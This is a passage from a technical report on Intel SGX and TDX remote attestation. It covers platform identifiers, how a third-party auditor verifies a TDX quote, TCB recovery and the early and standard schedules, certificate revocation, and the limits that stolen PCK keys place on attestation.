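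Each reset creates a new platform instance, so the server gets a new PIID, which identifies that instance. The PPID must change too. Intel's documents don't state this outright, but Intel's guide explains that the PPID comes from the platform keys, and a reset replaces those keys with random ones.

After a reset, a relying party cannot tell by comparing certificates that it is dealing with the same server. Every machine-specific identifier in the certificate has changed, and those that stay the same, such as the processor type, are common to many servers.

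Intel is better able to link the two instances because the PRIDs do not come from the platform keys. Both the old and the new manifest list the PRIDs of the same two processors, and both carry signatures that Intel checks against its certificates for those processors. If the operator used direct registration both times, Intel has stored both manifests and could compare them. With indirect registration, Intel could link the instances only if the metadata it stores includes the PRIDs or something equivalent, and its documentation does not specify whether it does. Intel does not say that it makes such comparisons. The operator could also compare the manifests if it has kept both.

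A reset may not permanently retire the old identity. Intel suggests in its guide that owners back up the key blobs in case someone erases the flash memory or resets SGX. Only the original processors can decrypt the blobs, but restoring them on the same server should bring back the old platform keys and the old PPID. In principle, an owner could switch one server between two registered identities.

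| Event | PPID and PIID | What the operator has to send to Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary restart | Same | Nothing |
| Removing a processor, or swapping sockets | Same | Nothing |
| Microcode update with a higher security version | Same | New manifest |
| Adding or replacing a processor with Intel's approval | Same | Request to add the package |
| Adding or replacing a processor with that procedure turned off | New | New manifest |
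| Factory reset, or loss of the key blobs | New, unless the owner restores a backup | New manifest |
| Change of registration service | New | Nothing, if the new service is not Intel's |

Where the identity stays the same, the PIID entries are based on the assumption that the PIID lasts as long as the platform instance, as its definition implies.

### Xeon Scalable servers with one processor

Servers with a single Xeon Scalable processor register in the same way. Intel's setup guide for TDX servers requires registration however many processors the machine has. Whether a server must register therefore depends on its processor line, not on the number of occupied sockets. Intel's PCS documentation allows "single-socket platforms" to request certificates without registering, but this must refer to machines such as those with a Xeon E.

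A case on Intel's support forum shows the difference. The user brenzi rented a server with one Xeon Gold processor, where an enclave had sealed important data. The hosting company replaced a damaged motherboard but kept the processor. Afterwards the enclave could not decrypt its data, and the server could not find a certificate. Someone who probably works for Intel (they called its registration program "our" tool) replied that such a server generates its keys as if it had several processors. The keys were random, and their encrypted copies were on the old motherboard. Without a backup the data was lost, and even a backup might not have been enough, because the sealing keys also depend on other values.

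Unlike on a server with a Xeon E, the new motherboard gave this server a new identity, although the processor was the same.

A Xeon Scalable server with one processor has platform keys and a platform instance, so it presumably gets its certificate from the Platform CA, as multi-package servers do. If so, a certificate issued by the Platform CA does not mean that the server has more than one processor.

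### What Intel holds on a registered server

Intel's documents show, or allow one to infer, that Intel has this information:

- It has a certificate for the registration key of each processor, for each security version of the microcode, and a record of any revocation. Intel has these before the server registers.
- For a direct registration, it has the manifest, which includes the PRIDs of the processors and the encrypted platform keys.
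- For an indirect registration, it has the platform metadata. Intel does not list the contents, but they must be enough to recognise the platform instance, because the service rejects a later direct registration.
- It has the PPID, PIID, processor type and patch level at least when it issues a PCK certificate, because it writes them into the certificate.
- When an operator adds a processor, it receives the identity of that processor and of the platform that the processor is joining.
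- It receives the network address from which each request comes and, if the request includes a subscription key, can tell which account the key belongs to. The service's documentation does not say whether Intel keeps either of these with the platform's record.

The documented registration request does not ask for the following:

- The owner's name. A subscription account might point to the company that sent the request, but direct registration does not require one, and the sender may not own the server.
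- The server's address or the data centre it is in. The network address is a poor substitute, because the request may come through a proxy or from a different computer.
- The server's use, including who rents it and what software it runs.

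## One TDX quote checked by a third party, step by step

Suppose a company runs its software in a TDX virtual machine on Google Cloud, and an outside auditor wants to check the machine before relying on its results. The auditor uses an ordinary computer without SGX or TDX to generate 64 random bytes, sends them to the virtual machine and gets back a quote that should contain them. Google's tutorial *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* gives commands for creating and checking a quote, both on the same virtual machine for demonstration. An auditor would run the checks on its own computer, because whoever controls the virtual machine could make it print any result.

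### How the server creates the quote

By the time the auditor's request arrives, the quoting enclave has an attestation key and the PCE has used the PCK to certify it. Intel (2023) describes the steps for each new quote in the manual for its TDX quote libraries:

1. A program in the trust domain passes the auditor's 64 bytes to the TDX module.
2. The TDX module collects the trust domain's measurements. The processor adds a measurement of the module itself and authenticates the result with a secret key. The result is called a TD report.
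3. The trust domain sends the TD report to the quoting enclave, which runs outside the trust domain because trust domains do not support SGX. The server operator provides the connection.
4. The quoting enclave has the processor check the TD report, signs it with the attestation key and attaches the certificates.

The operator's software carries both the report and the finished quote, so it can delay or discard them. If it changes the report, the processor's check in step 4 fails. If it changes the signed part of the quote, the auditor's signature check fails.

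### The parts of the quote

Intel's manual defines two versions of the format. A version 4 quote has these parts, leaving out short fields that only give the type or length of what follows:

| Part | Size in bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 48 | Format version, signature type, a code for SGX or TDX, the vendor of the quoting enclave and a platform identifier |
| Quote body | 584 | Measurements, settings and version numbers of the trust domain and the TDX module, and the auditor's 64 bytes |
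| Quote signature | 64 | Signature over the header and body, made with the attestation key |
| Attestation key | 64 | The public half |
| Quoting enclave report | 384 | The quoting enclave's identity and a hash that covers the attestation key |
| Signature on that report | 64 | Made with the PCK |
| Authentication data | Variable | Extra data from the quoting enclave, which may be empty |
| Certification data | Variable | The PCK certificate, the intermediate certificate and Intel's root certificate |

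The body starts with 16 one-byte version numbers for TDX components. It then contains a measurement of the TDX module, several groups of flags, a measurement of the trust domain's initial contents and four registers for measurements of software the domain loads later. Each measurement is 48 bytes long. Three more 48-byte fields can identify the trust domain's configuration and the owner of the virtual machine, who may have no connection with the owner of the server. The last 64 bytes are the report data, where the auditor should find its random number.

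Version 5 can also hold a longer body for TDX 1.5, which can replace the TDX module without stopping the trust domains. This body therefore has two lists of version numbers, one from when the trust domain started and one from when it requested the quote.

### Checking the signatures

The auditor starts with the certificates and works down to the quote:

1. **Certificate chain.** The auditor compares the root certificate in the quote with a copy of Intel's root certificate that it already trusts. It then verifies the root's signature on the intermediate certificate and the intermediate authority's signature on the PCK certificate. The auditor needs its own copy because a forger could attach a root certificate of their own.
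2. **Revocation lists.** The auditor gets one list from the root authority and another from the authority that issued the PCK certificate. It rejects the quote if any certificate in the chain is on them.
3. **PCK signature.** The auditor uses the public key in the PCK certificate to verify the signature on the quoting enclave report.
4. **Attestation key.** The auditor computes the SHA-256 hash of the attestation key followed by the authentication data. The quoting enclave report has its own 64-byte data field, which must contain this hash followed by 32 zero bytes. Without this check, an attacker could copy a genuine quoting enclave report and put their own key next to it.
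5. **Quote signature.** The auditor uses the attestation key to verify the signature over the 632 bytes of the header and body.

If all five checks succeed, an enclave on a genuine Intel platform vouched for the key that signed the quote. The auditor does not yet know whether that enclave was Intel's quoting enclave, because an operator can install one from another signer. Intel notes that trust in a quote from such an enclave is not rooted in Intel.

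### Checking the quoting enclave

To rule this out, the auditor compares the quoting enclave's report with the enclave identity, a signed description of Intel's own quoting enclave. The hash of the signer's key and the product number must match exactly. The enclave's attributes and one other group of settings must match only in the bits selected by a mask.

The enclave identity also lists security version numbers, each with a status. In the PCS documentation's sample data, the TDX quoting enclave has product number 2, and version 3 is up to date. The sample lists no lower version, so a quoting enclave at version 2 would not match any level and would have the status "not supported".

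The PCE may have signed the quoting enclave's report well before the server created the quote, so the version numbers in the report can be older than those of the quoting enclave now running.

### Matching the patch level

The auditor next checks whether the server has Intel's security updates. It reads the FMSPC, the code for the type of platform, from the PCK certificate and gets Intel's TDX TCB information for that type. This is a signed list of patch levels, each with a status. According to Intel, the auditor goes through the list in order:

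1. It compares the 16 component SVNs in the PCK certificate with the 16 in the level. If any is lower than the level requires, it moves to the next level.
2. It compares the PCESVN in the certificate with the one in the level. If the certificate's is lower, it moves to the next level.
3. It compares the TDX version numbers in the quote body with those in the level. If any is lower, it moves to the next level.
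4. If all the numbers are high enough, it reads the status of that level and stops.

If the auditor reaches the end of the list without a match, the server's patch level is not supported. Each number has to be high enough on its own, so a recent version of one component can't make up for an old version of another.

TDX needs an extra check because a platform may support more than one TDX module. The quote body contains 16 version numbers, in positions 0 to 15. Position 0 contains the module's security version, and position 1 contains its major version. If the major version is 0, the auditor compares all 16 numbers in the third step. If it is 1 or higher, the auditor skips positions 0 and 1 in that step and checks the module separately.

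For this check, the auditor looks in the TCB information for an entry with the module's major version. The entry has its own list of levels, each with a security version and a status. The auditor takes the first level whose security version is no higher than the value at position 0 in the quote. If there is no such entry, or no level is low enough, the module is not supported.

The auditor can get separate statuses for the platform, the TDX module and the quoting enclave, and the cautious choice is to act on the worst one.

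### A worked example

The PCS documentation includes sample TDX TCB information for the FMSPC 50806F000000, dated 13 April 2022. It has two levels, which differ only in PCESVN, date and status:

| | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| SGX components 01 to 08 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 2 |
| SGX components 09 to 16 | All 0 | All 0 |
| PCESVN | 11 | 5 |
| TDX positions 0, 1 and 2 | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
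| TDX positions 3 to 15 | All 0 | All 0 |
| Date of the level | 10 November 2021 | 4 January 2018 |
| Status | UpToDate | OutOfDate |

Five imaginary servers show how the matching works. Any number that the next table leaves out is the same as in the sample.

| Server | SGX component 04 | PCESVN | TDX positions 0, 1 and 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 11 | 2, 0, 1 | UpToDate |
| B | 2 | 10 | 2, 0, 1 | OutOfDate |
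| C | 2 | 4 | 2, 0, 1 | Not supported |
| D | 1 | 11 | 2, 0, 1 | Not supported |
| E | 2 | 11 | 3, 1, 1 | Platform UpToDate, module not supported |

Server A meets every requirement of the first level. Server B has the same components, but its PCESVN of 10 is below the required 11, so the auditor moves to the second level. Server B meets that level, which requires a PCESVN of only 5, and its status is therefore OutOfDate. Intel's list has no level with a PCESVN between 5 and 11, so server B gets the same status and date as a server whose PCE is five versions older.

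Server C's PCESVN is too low for either level. Server D has the newest PCE, but it meets neither level because one of its components is too old and both levels require the same component versions.

Server E's TDX module has major version 1, so the auditor ignores positions 0 and 1 when comparing levels, and the platform matches the first level. The sample has no separate module entries, so the module check fails. If Intel added an entry for major version 1 that listed security version 4 as UpToDate and 2 as OutOfDate, server E's module would be OutOfDate because its security version is 3.

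The SGX components and the PCESVN come from the certificate, which may describe a lower patch level than the server has. If server B's operator installed the newest PCE but kept using the old certificate, the auditor would still get OutOfDate.

### What a verifier may do with each status

Intel defines seven statuses for a platform. Its verification software can also return results for trust domains that started before an update, for invalid signatures and for unspecified errors.

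| Result | Meaning | What the auditor may do |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has the required updates | Go on to the remaining checks |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The platform has the updates, but the software in the trust domain may need its own protection against some flaws | Accept if the measurements match software that has this protection |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The platform has the updates, but a hardware setting may leave it vulnerable | Read Intel's advisories, and ask the operator to change the setting or accept the risk |
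| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the above problems may apply | Deal with both |
| OutOfDate | The platform lacks required updates | Refuse, or apply a policy of its own |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The platform lacks updates and may also have an unsafe setting | Refuse, or apply a policy of its own and deal with the setting |
| Relaunch advised, with or without a configuration problem | The platform has the updates, but the trust domain started under an older version | Ask the owner to restart the trust domain, and consider replacing secrets it held |
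| Revoked | The platform is not trustworthy | Refuse |
| Invalid signature or unspecified error | Verification failed | Refuse |

The TCB information can also list the security advisories that explain a status other than UpToDate, so the auditor can look up the flaws that affect the server.

An auditor that follows Intel's strict policy accepts a quote only if verification finishes without an error, none of the verification data has expired and the result is UpToDate. The auditor needs a reliable clock to check for expired data.

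Intel also describes less strict policies. The auditor can allow a grace period by comparing the date of the matching level with a cutoff date it chooses. Server B's level is dated 4 January 2018, so a six-month grace period would not have covered it in April 2022. An auditor concerned with one flaw can compare the level's date with the date of the advisory. If the level's date is the same or later, the platform has the fix for that flaw and for those in all earlier advisories.

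An auditor without a reliable clock can compare sequence numbers and refuse data with a lower number than it has seen before. Intel raises a number in the TCB information and enclave identities each time it updates this data, and revocation lists have their own numbers.

Intel treats the status as an objective assessment of which updates are present, and leaves the relying party to decide whether to trust the server. A relying party might accept an OutOfDate server if it lacks only fixes for very minor flaws. Intel says relying parties should make no such exception for a revoked platform or an invalid signature.

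Two auditors can also get different statuses for the same quote on the same day, because Intel offers the TCB information on an early and a standard schedule. The early version may already require an update that the standard version does not.

### Checking the software and the nonce

A quote can pass every check so far and still come from a trust domain that runs malicious software. Intel leaves checking the contents of the quote body to the verifier, because only the verifier knows what software it expects.

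The auditor first checks that the debug flags are zero. In debug mode, the host can read the trust domain's memory, so Intel advises against giving a trust domain in that mode real secrets. Other flags can affect security, depending on the operating system.

The auditor then compares the measurements with values it trusts. By convention, the virtual firmware records its measurements in the first two registers, and the operating system and applications use the other two. The auditor may have to get the trusted values from several suppliers.

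Google publishes signed reference values for its official firmware, which the auditor can use to check the measurement of the trust domain's initial contents. A public tool takes the measurement from the quote, downloads the matching record and checks Google's signature. This shows that the firmware is Google's, but not that it is free of flaws.

For its 2025 report *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, the Athens security company CENSUS tried to predict the measurements of a machine on Google Cloud. The testers built an Ubuntu image, started it in a trust domain and compared the expected values with those in the quote. Their value for the second register matched exactly. Google's tool reproduced the firmware measurement, but part of the firmware's source code remained opaque. The testers did not calculate the first register in advance because its value was harder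 to reproduce. An auditor may therefore be able to verify every signature without being able to explain every measurement independently.

Finally, the auditor compares the report data with the nonce, the random bytes it sent. A match shows that the quote is new.

Even with a nonce, a dishonest company can forward the auditor's bytes to a different server that runs the approved software. To prevent this, the report data can contain a shorter nonce and the hash of a key for an encrypted connection, much as in Knauth and colleagues' design. The auditor still does not know where the trust domain at the other end of the connection is.

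### Where the verification data comes from

The quote includes the PCK certificate, but the auditor still needs the rest of the verification data, which Intel calls collateral. Intel's Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) supplies most of it, and the root authority's revocation list is available at an address given in the root certificate.

| Data | What a request contains about the server |
|---|---|
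| TDX TCB information | The FMSPC |
| Identity of the quoting enclave | Nothing |
| Revocation list for PCK certificates | Whether the Processor CA or the Platform CA issued the certificate |
| Revocation list of the root authority | Nothing |
| PCK certificate, which the operator requests | The encrypted PPID or the platform manifest, usually with the patch level |

Intel's documentation is inconsistent about which requests need a subscription. It labels almost every type of request "Subscription Required", but its detailed descriptions list a subscription key field only for PCK certificate requests, and that field is optional. Google's tutorial downloads the collateral without a key, so an auditor apparently does not need an account with Intel.

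The auditor can also get collateral from a Provisioning Certificate Caching Service (PCCS), the caching server that many data centres run. Intel supplies the software for it as part of DCAP. Intel's *API Specification for PCCS* describes three modes:

- In LAZY mode, the cache contacts Intel when someone asks for data that it does not have.
- In REQ mode, it gets a server's certificates from Intel when the operator submits that server's details, and it does not contact Intel for later requests.
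- In OFFLINE mode, it never contacts Intel, and an administrator loads the data.

Anyone who can reach the cache can read collateral and request a PCK certificate, because the specification lists no password or token for these requests. Submitting a server's details requires a user token, and listing the servers or loading data requires an administrator token. The list contains each server's QE-ID, patch level and encrypted PPID, and its platform manifest if it has one.

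Intel signs the collateral, so the auditor does not have to trust the cache operator to leave it unchanged. The operator could still supply an old copy, so the auditor has to check the dates and sequence numbers. The sample TCB information, for example, lists its next update as 13 May 2022, one month after Intel issued it.

### What Intel learns from a check

If the auditor downloads collateral from Intel during the check, Intel receives the auditor's network address and the FMSPC, but not the quote, the PPID or the PCK certificate. Intel can infer only that someone at that address is interested in that type of platform.

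The auditor can reveal even less to Intel by fetching the data in advance. Intel's manual for its SGX quote libraries describes a function for this, intended for verifiers that won't have internet access during the check (Intel, 2025). The auditor can then verify any number of quotes from that type of platform offline until the data expires, and Intel cannot tell how many it checked or when. If the auditor uses someone else's cache, Intel sees at most the cache's address.

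Intel already knows from the server's registration that it exists, but does not learn from an offline check who is verifying its quotes.

### Software for checking quotes

An auditor can choose from several kinds of verification software:

| Option | Where the check runs | What the auditor has to trust besides Intel's certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's verification library | Any suitable computer | The library and the computer |
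| Intel's verification enclave | A computer with SGX | Intel's enclave and that computer's processor |
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel's online service | The service |
| An independent verifier, such as Google's go-tdx-guest | Any suitable computer | The verifier's code and the computer |

Intel's verification library is the simplest choice for an auditor with its own computer. The auditor cannot prove to anyone else that the library ran correctly, and malware on the computer could change the result.

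The quote verification enclave makes the same checks inside SGX. It produces a report that includes a hash of the quote, the date and the result. Another enclave on the same computer can verify that report. This is useful if the auditor's software runs in a cloud the auditor does not trust, but it adds little on a computer the auditor controls. Both the library and the enclave accept only quotes from Intel's quoting enclave.

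CENSUS tested Intel Trust Authority, an online service, by sending it a quote and an account key. The service returned a signed token with the measurements, the patch status and the results of any policies the customer had set up. The client still has to verify the token's signature, compare the nonce and decide whether the patch status is good enough. CENSUS describes the service as an additional party that the client must trust.

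When Trust Authority checks a quote, Intel receives the whole quote, including the measurements and the PPID in the certificate, and can connect them with the account that sent it. An auditor that does not want Intel to know which servers it examines should check quotes itself.

CENSUS advises clients to check the measurements themselves and not rely only on the service's verdict, partly because Intel could use a server's PCK to sign another attestation key. The advice is sound, but it would not stop that attack, because someone who can forge a quote can put the expected measurements in it.

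Google's open-source go-tdx-guest checks the signatures and the patch status without Intel's library. The tutorial uses separate options to turn on downloading collateral and checking for revocation. A user who leaves them out may get a success message for a less thorough check. The tutorial's command also specifies a nonce but no expected measurements, so the message "TDX Quote verified successfully" does not mean that the trust domain runs approved software. Google uses a second tool to check the firmware.

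### Which identifiers the quote exposes

The auditor set out to check software, but the quote also lets it recognise the server. The certification data at the end of the quote has a type number, which determines how much it reveals about the platform:

| Type | Contents | Can the recipient read the PPID? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PPID, patch level and PCE-ID | Yes |
| 2 | The same, with the PPID encrypted under a 2048-bit RSA key | No |
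| 3 | The same, with the PPID encrypted under a 3072-bit RSA key | No |
| 4 | PCK certificate alone (not currently supported) | Yes |
| 5 | PCK certificate with its full chain | Yes |
| 6 | Quoting enclave report, with another set of certification data inside it | Depends on the inner type |
| 7 | Platform manifest (not currently supported) | Not directly |

A version 4 TDX quote uses certification data type 6, which contains type 5. Intel's verification software supports only type 5 for the certificates. Everyone who receives a standard TDX quote therefore also receives the PPID.

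The auditor does not have to search for the PPID, because Intel's verification library can return it and the Platform Instance ID (PIID) along with the result. In a comment in its definition of this data, Intel writes that the PPID can be used for "platform ownership checks". Intel evidently expects some verifiers to compare the PPID with a list of known servers.

The quote contains several other values that can link it to earlier quotes:

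| Identifier | Location in the quote | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| PPID and PIID | PCK certificate | When the server creates a new platform instance |
| PCK public key | PCK certificate | With a certificate for another patch level, or a new platform instance |
| QE-ID | Header | When the owner changes the owner epoch or erases the firmware's flash memory |
| Attestation key | After the quote signature | With some security updates, or a new owner epoch |

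Intel's TDX manual describes the header entry as a platform identifier that connects a PCK certificate with an encrypted PPID and is the same in every quote from one quoting enclave on one platform. This matches the description of the QE-ID in Intel's SGX manual.

According to that manual, the quoting enclave derives the QE-ID from its sealing key with the version numbers set to zero, so updates do not change the QE-ID. The sealing key also depends on the owner epoch, so a new owner epoch changes the QE-ID.

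The quoting enclave also derives the attestation key from the sealing key, but uses the current version numbers. It can recreate the same key after a restart, so two quotes with the same attestation key came from the same server. An owner could make the server harder to recognise by changing the owner epoch, which would replace the QE-ID and the attestation key but not the PPID.

Encrypted certification data would not fully solve this. The encryption includes random data, so the recipient cannot match two encrypted copies of the same PPID, but the QE-ID in the header would still match. Someone with access to the data centre's cache could apparently also use the QE-ID, PCE-ID and patch level from the quote to request the PCK certificate and read the PPID in it.

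The authentication data could reveal more than an identifier, since Intel suggests that a quoting enclave could use this field to record the customer, geography or network. The PCK signature covers the field, so any later change would invalidate the signature, but the PCE does not check whether the contents are true. An auditor who found a location there would have to trust whoever wrote the quoting enclave and supplied it with that location.

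## A security update and a compromised key: how certificates are replaced and revoked

When a security update raises a server's patch level, Intel issues a new PCK certificate, and the server keeps its identity. Someone who steals the server's key can use that identity on a different machine. Intel can revoke the certificate, but only if it finds out about the theft.

### The TCB recovery of August 2025

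After Intel fixes a flaw in SGX or TDX, relying parties need a way to tell which servers have the fix. Intel's process for this is called TCB recovery, and each recovery has a number. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, number 20 began on 12 August 2025 and covered six groups of flaws. Intel's table lists four of them as affecting Xeon 6 processors with P-cores (performance cores):

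| Intel advisory | Fix | How the operator installs it |
|---|---|---|
| SA-01367 and SA-01313 | Microcode that loads with the BIOS | Install a new BIOS from the server's manufacturer and restart |
| SA-01311 | Microcode that the operating system can load | Load it while the server runs, if the hypervisor supports this, or after a restart |
| SA-01312 | TDX module 2.0.08 | Replace the module while the server runs, if the hypervisor supports this, or after a restart |

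Other processors needed different fixes, and the 3rd generation of Xeon Scalable needed none. On a two-socket server with affected Xeon 6 processors, the recovery works like this:

1. Intel publishes the advisories and releases the fixes. It also publishes TCB information that requires them, and makes PCK certificates available for the new patch level.
2. The operator installs the new BIOS and TDX module and restarts the server. The processor's security version rises, so the PCE can now derive a new PCK.
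3. The server produces an updated platform manifest, which the operator sends to Intel.
4. Intel calculates the public half of the new PCK and issues a certificate for it. The operator stores the certificate in its cache.
5. The PCE certifies the attestation key with the new PCK, and the server's quotes now contain the new certificate.
6. A relying party with the new TCB information checks a quote and gets the status UpToDate.

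Step 3 is necessary because this recovery changed firmware other than the TDX module. Intel's setup guide requires a new registration in every such case, even if Intel has stored the server's platform keys. This is probably because the update adds a platform key that Intel does not yet have. A Xeon E server can skip this step because Intel can already calculate all its keys.

If the operator forgets to send the manifest, Intel's certificate service returns "Not available" instead of the new certificate. The server can still use its old certificate, but a relying party with the new TCB information will get an OutOfDate result even though the server has the patch.

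### What changes and what stays the same

Recovery 21, which began on 10 February 2026, was simpler because it concerned only TDX and the fix was a new module. It followed two advisories, and Intel (2026) rated the flaws in one of them as high severity. Operators of Xeon 6 servers with P-cores had to install module version 2.0.14 but did not have to register their servers again. The module's version is in the body of the quote and does not affect the PCK, so the old certificate should still work.

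| Identifier | After recovery 20, with new BIOS microcode | After recovery 21, with a new TDX module only |
|---|---|---|
| PPID and PIID | Same | Same |
| FMSPC | Same | Same |
| QE-ID | Same | Same |
| PCK public key | New | Same |
| Serial number of the PCK certificate | New | Same, unless Intel reissues the certificate |
| Patch level in the certificate | Higher | Same |
| Attestation key | Probably new | Probably the same |
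| TDX module version in the quote | Higher | Higher |

The table follows from how the server derives each value. Someone who identifies servers by PCK would lose track of this one in August 2025, but someone who uses the PPID or PIID would still recognize it. Anyone who collects quotes from the same server over time can also see roughly when its operator installed each update.

### Early and standard verdicts

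If Intel made every relying party enforce a new fix at once, servers without it would fail strict checks, and their customers could lose service. Intel therefore publishes new TCB information on two schedules. The "early" version commonly appears on the day Intel discloses the flaws, and the "standard" version commonly follows 12 months later. A relying party that doesn't specify a version gets the standard one.

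The two versions can give different results for the same server on the same day. Take an imaginary Xeon 6 server with P-cores that had every update in July 2025 but has received none since. The numbers in this table show which recovery each version reflects:

| Date of the check | Early | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 19: UpToDate | Below 19: UpToDate |
| 1 September 2025 | 20: OutOfDate | Below 19: UpToDate |
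| 1 June 2026 | 21: OutOfDate | 19: UpToDate |
| 1 September 2026 | 21 or higher: OutOfDate | 20: OutOfDate |

For a year after disclosure, this server passes the default check even without the fixes. Intel warns that conclusions from one version do not apply to the other. Calling a server "up to date" therefore means little without specifying the version.

The grace period used to be much shorter. According to Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, the valid versions were once at most six weeks apart. Intel extended this gap to six months for a recovery in March 2024 and to 12 months for one in November 2024. Beekman, who works at Fortanix, which sells products that check quotes, argues that an operator could delay updates for a year without the workload owner being able to tell.

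This criticism applies mainly to relying parties that get their TCB information from a source other than Intel, such as the operator's cache. A relying party that asks Intel for the early version gets the newest requirements. But according to Beekman, one that received a signed file from a cache had no signed record of which version was the newest. Fortanix raised the problem with Intel in September 2024.

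### Evaluation data numbers

In April 2025 Intel began to publish a signed list of TCB evaluation data numbers. Intel raises the number with each recovery, at the same time for all processor types and for the identities of its enclaves. TCB information already contained the number, but a relying party can now compare it with the list and refuse data that is too old for its policy.

A relying party can also request TCB information by number. On 1 June 2026, the standard version was number 19 and the early version was number 21, so Intel's service would have supplied 19, 20 or 21. It would have returned the error "Gone" for 18 and "Not Found" for 22.

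Scott_R_Intel's *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* explains why an operator might want a number between those of the standard and early versions. A second recovery can begin before the first one's 12 months are over. The early version then requires the fixes from both recoveries, and the standard version requires neither. An operator that has finished only the first recovery can use that recovery's number to get TCB information that matches its servers.

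### When the status is misleading

A patch can be available before attestation checks for it. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a medium-severity flaw in Xeon 6 processors with TDX and released new microcode. Intel says in its advisory that it plans a TCB recovery but gives no date. Until that recovery begins, a quote can have the status UpToDate on either schedule even if the server lacks this fix.

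Intel's data can also be wrong. After recovery 19, in May 2025, the early version required a BIOS update on some servers that should have needed only microcode loaded by the operating system. Intel called this "over-enforcing" and scheduled a correction for 8 August, after which operators had to get new PCK certificates and refresh their caches. For almost three months, a relying party could have rejected correctly patched servers.

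A different problem affected Intel's verification library during recoveries 18 and 20. The library could omit some of the security advisories that apply to a TDX module, although the status and date it returned were correct. Intel fixed this in DCAP version 1.24, released in late 2025.

Intel stops assessing a processor for flaws at the end of its servicing lifetime. From the next recovery onwards, Intel no longer gives servers with that processor a positive attestation result. Such a server can still sign quotes, and its certificate still contains the same PPID, so a relying party can recognise the server long after it should have stopped trusting it with secrets.

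### What Intel can revoke

An out-of-date server needs a patch, but a server whose key someone has copied needs a different key. Intel has several ways to make relying parties reject the old one. Intel's certificate specification describes three revocation lists, one from each certificate authority:

| List | What it can revoke | What a revocation affects |
|---|---|---|
| Root CA list | The certificates of the Processor CA and Platform CA, and the TCB signing certificate | All servers under that authority, or Intel's signed data about patch levels |
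| Processor CA list | PCK certificates for single-package platforms | One server at one patch level |
| Platform CA list | PCK certificates for multi-package platforms | One server at one patch level |

A verifier checks the signature and date of each revocation list, then searches the list for the serial numbers of the quote's certificates. The lists don't cover Intel's root certificate, so if someone stole the root key, relying parties would have to stop trusting that certificate and install another.

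Revoking one PCK certificate doesn't bar the whole server, because the server has a separate certificate for each patch level. Intel would have to add the certificate for every patch level whose key might be compromised to its revocation list. Readers can't tell which server a listed serial number belongs to unless they already have a copy of the certificate.

Separately from the lists, Intel's registration service can reject a manifest that contains a revoked processor package. This could stop a processor from returning under a new identity after a factory reset, since the packages keep their registration IDs. Intel can also mark a patch level as Revoked in the TCB information, but this affects every server of that type at that level.

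Intel's documents contain little evidence of how often it uses these powers. The setup guide includes a sample root list that, when decoded, shows an issue date of 3 April 2023, a next update on 2 April 2024 and no revoked certificates. The sample was valid for a year, although the guide tells operators to refresh their verification data at least every 30 days. If Intel had revoked an intermediate certificate in May 2023, a verifier that kept the April list until it expired would have missed the revocation for 11 months.

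Neither the guide nor the certificate specification gives an example of a revoked PCK certificate. Anyone can download Intel's current revocation lists to see whether they contain any.

### The keys recovered in 2025

In 2025, researchers with physical access to fully patched servers recovered signing keys that Intel had certified. Intel's security announcement of 28 October, *TEE.fail* (2025), named after the researchers' paper, lists Xeon 6 and the 4th and 5th generations of Xeon Scalable as affected. These are the lines that support TDX. Two research groups had earlier published attacks on the 3rd generation of Xeon Scalable, and the new paper extends one group's work.

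Intel states in the announcement that physical attacks of this type remain outside what SGX and TDX protect against. That does not make the recovered keys less usable. Intel does not offer a patch in the announcement or mention revoking any certificates. Recovery 21 and the August 2026 advisory came later but concern other flaws.

In the Intel support forum thread *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod asked what a server owner should do after such a theft. Elod pointed out that someone could copy a key months or years before the buyer installs the server, for example from a second-hand processor, and use it later. Elod also asked whether a physical audit followed by locking up the server would be enough. The thread shows no replies.

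Locking up a server can prevent later copying, but it doesn't help with a key that someone has already copied. Intel's descriptions of its keys suggest that the owner of a Xeon Scalable or Xeon 6 server could partly solve this by doing a factory reset after locking it up, then registering it again. The server would then have a new PCK, which the thief would not have.

But the old certificate would remain valid until it expired, possibly years later, or Intel revoked it. A relying party would have to know that the server's new PPID had replaced the old one, and refuse quotes with the old PPID. A Xeon E server cannot replace its keys this way because its factory keys are permanent.

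A TCB recovery can also make a stolen PCK less useful. A thief who has only the key for an old patch level cannot calculate the key for the new one, and relying parties that require the new level will reject the thief's quotes. Relying parties that use the standard version get this protection a year late. The protection also requires a recovery that changes the PCK, as number 20 did. A recovery like number 21 would not help, because a thief who can forge quotes can put any TDX module version in them. If the thief still has physical access to the server, they may be able to copy the new key too.

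### Having the key and having the server

A valid signature proves that someone has the private key, but it proves that the original server produced the quote only if the key has never left that server. Someone who steals a PCK can certify their own attestation key and use it to sign quotes on an ordinary computer anywhere. These quotes would contain the original server's certificate, including its PPID.

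A nonce would not expose the thief, because the thief can sign new quotes at any time. The original server can keep working normally, so its owner may not notice the theft.

This matters most when the relying party wants to check the operator itself. The operator has physical access to its servers, possibly for years, and may have a reason to make a server appear to be running when it is switched off or somewhere else. If the operator could copy the keys of 100 servers, it could answer requests for all 100 from one computer, and the relying party would see 100 different PPIDs and 100 valid certificate chains.

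Revocation does not help until someone discovers that a key was stolen and tells Intel. An operator that copied its own keys would have no reason to report it. If the key was stolen from an honest owner, revocation also disables the old identity of the owner's server, which then needs a new key before anyone can trust its quotes again.

### Detecting two users of one identity

To discover that two machines are using one identity, someone would have to collect quotes from many relying parties and compare those with the same PPID, which DCAP does not require anyone to do.

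The investigator would need a sign that two quotes came from different machines, because one server normally produces many quotes. One such sign might be two attestation keys in use at the same time for the same quoting enclave and PCK certificate. Intel's quoting enclave recreates the same attestation key after a restart, so a second key would be suspicious. It could also have an innocent explanation, such as a change of the owner epoch between the two quotes. A thief who had also copied the original attestation key would not leave this sign.

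The standard quote format has no counter that increases with each quote. Such a counter would make a copied key easier to detect, because two machines using the same key would eventually use the same number.

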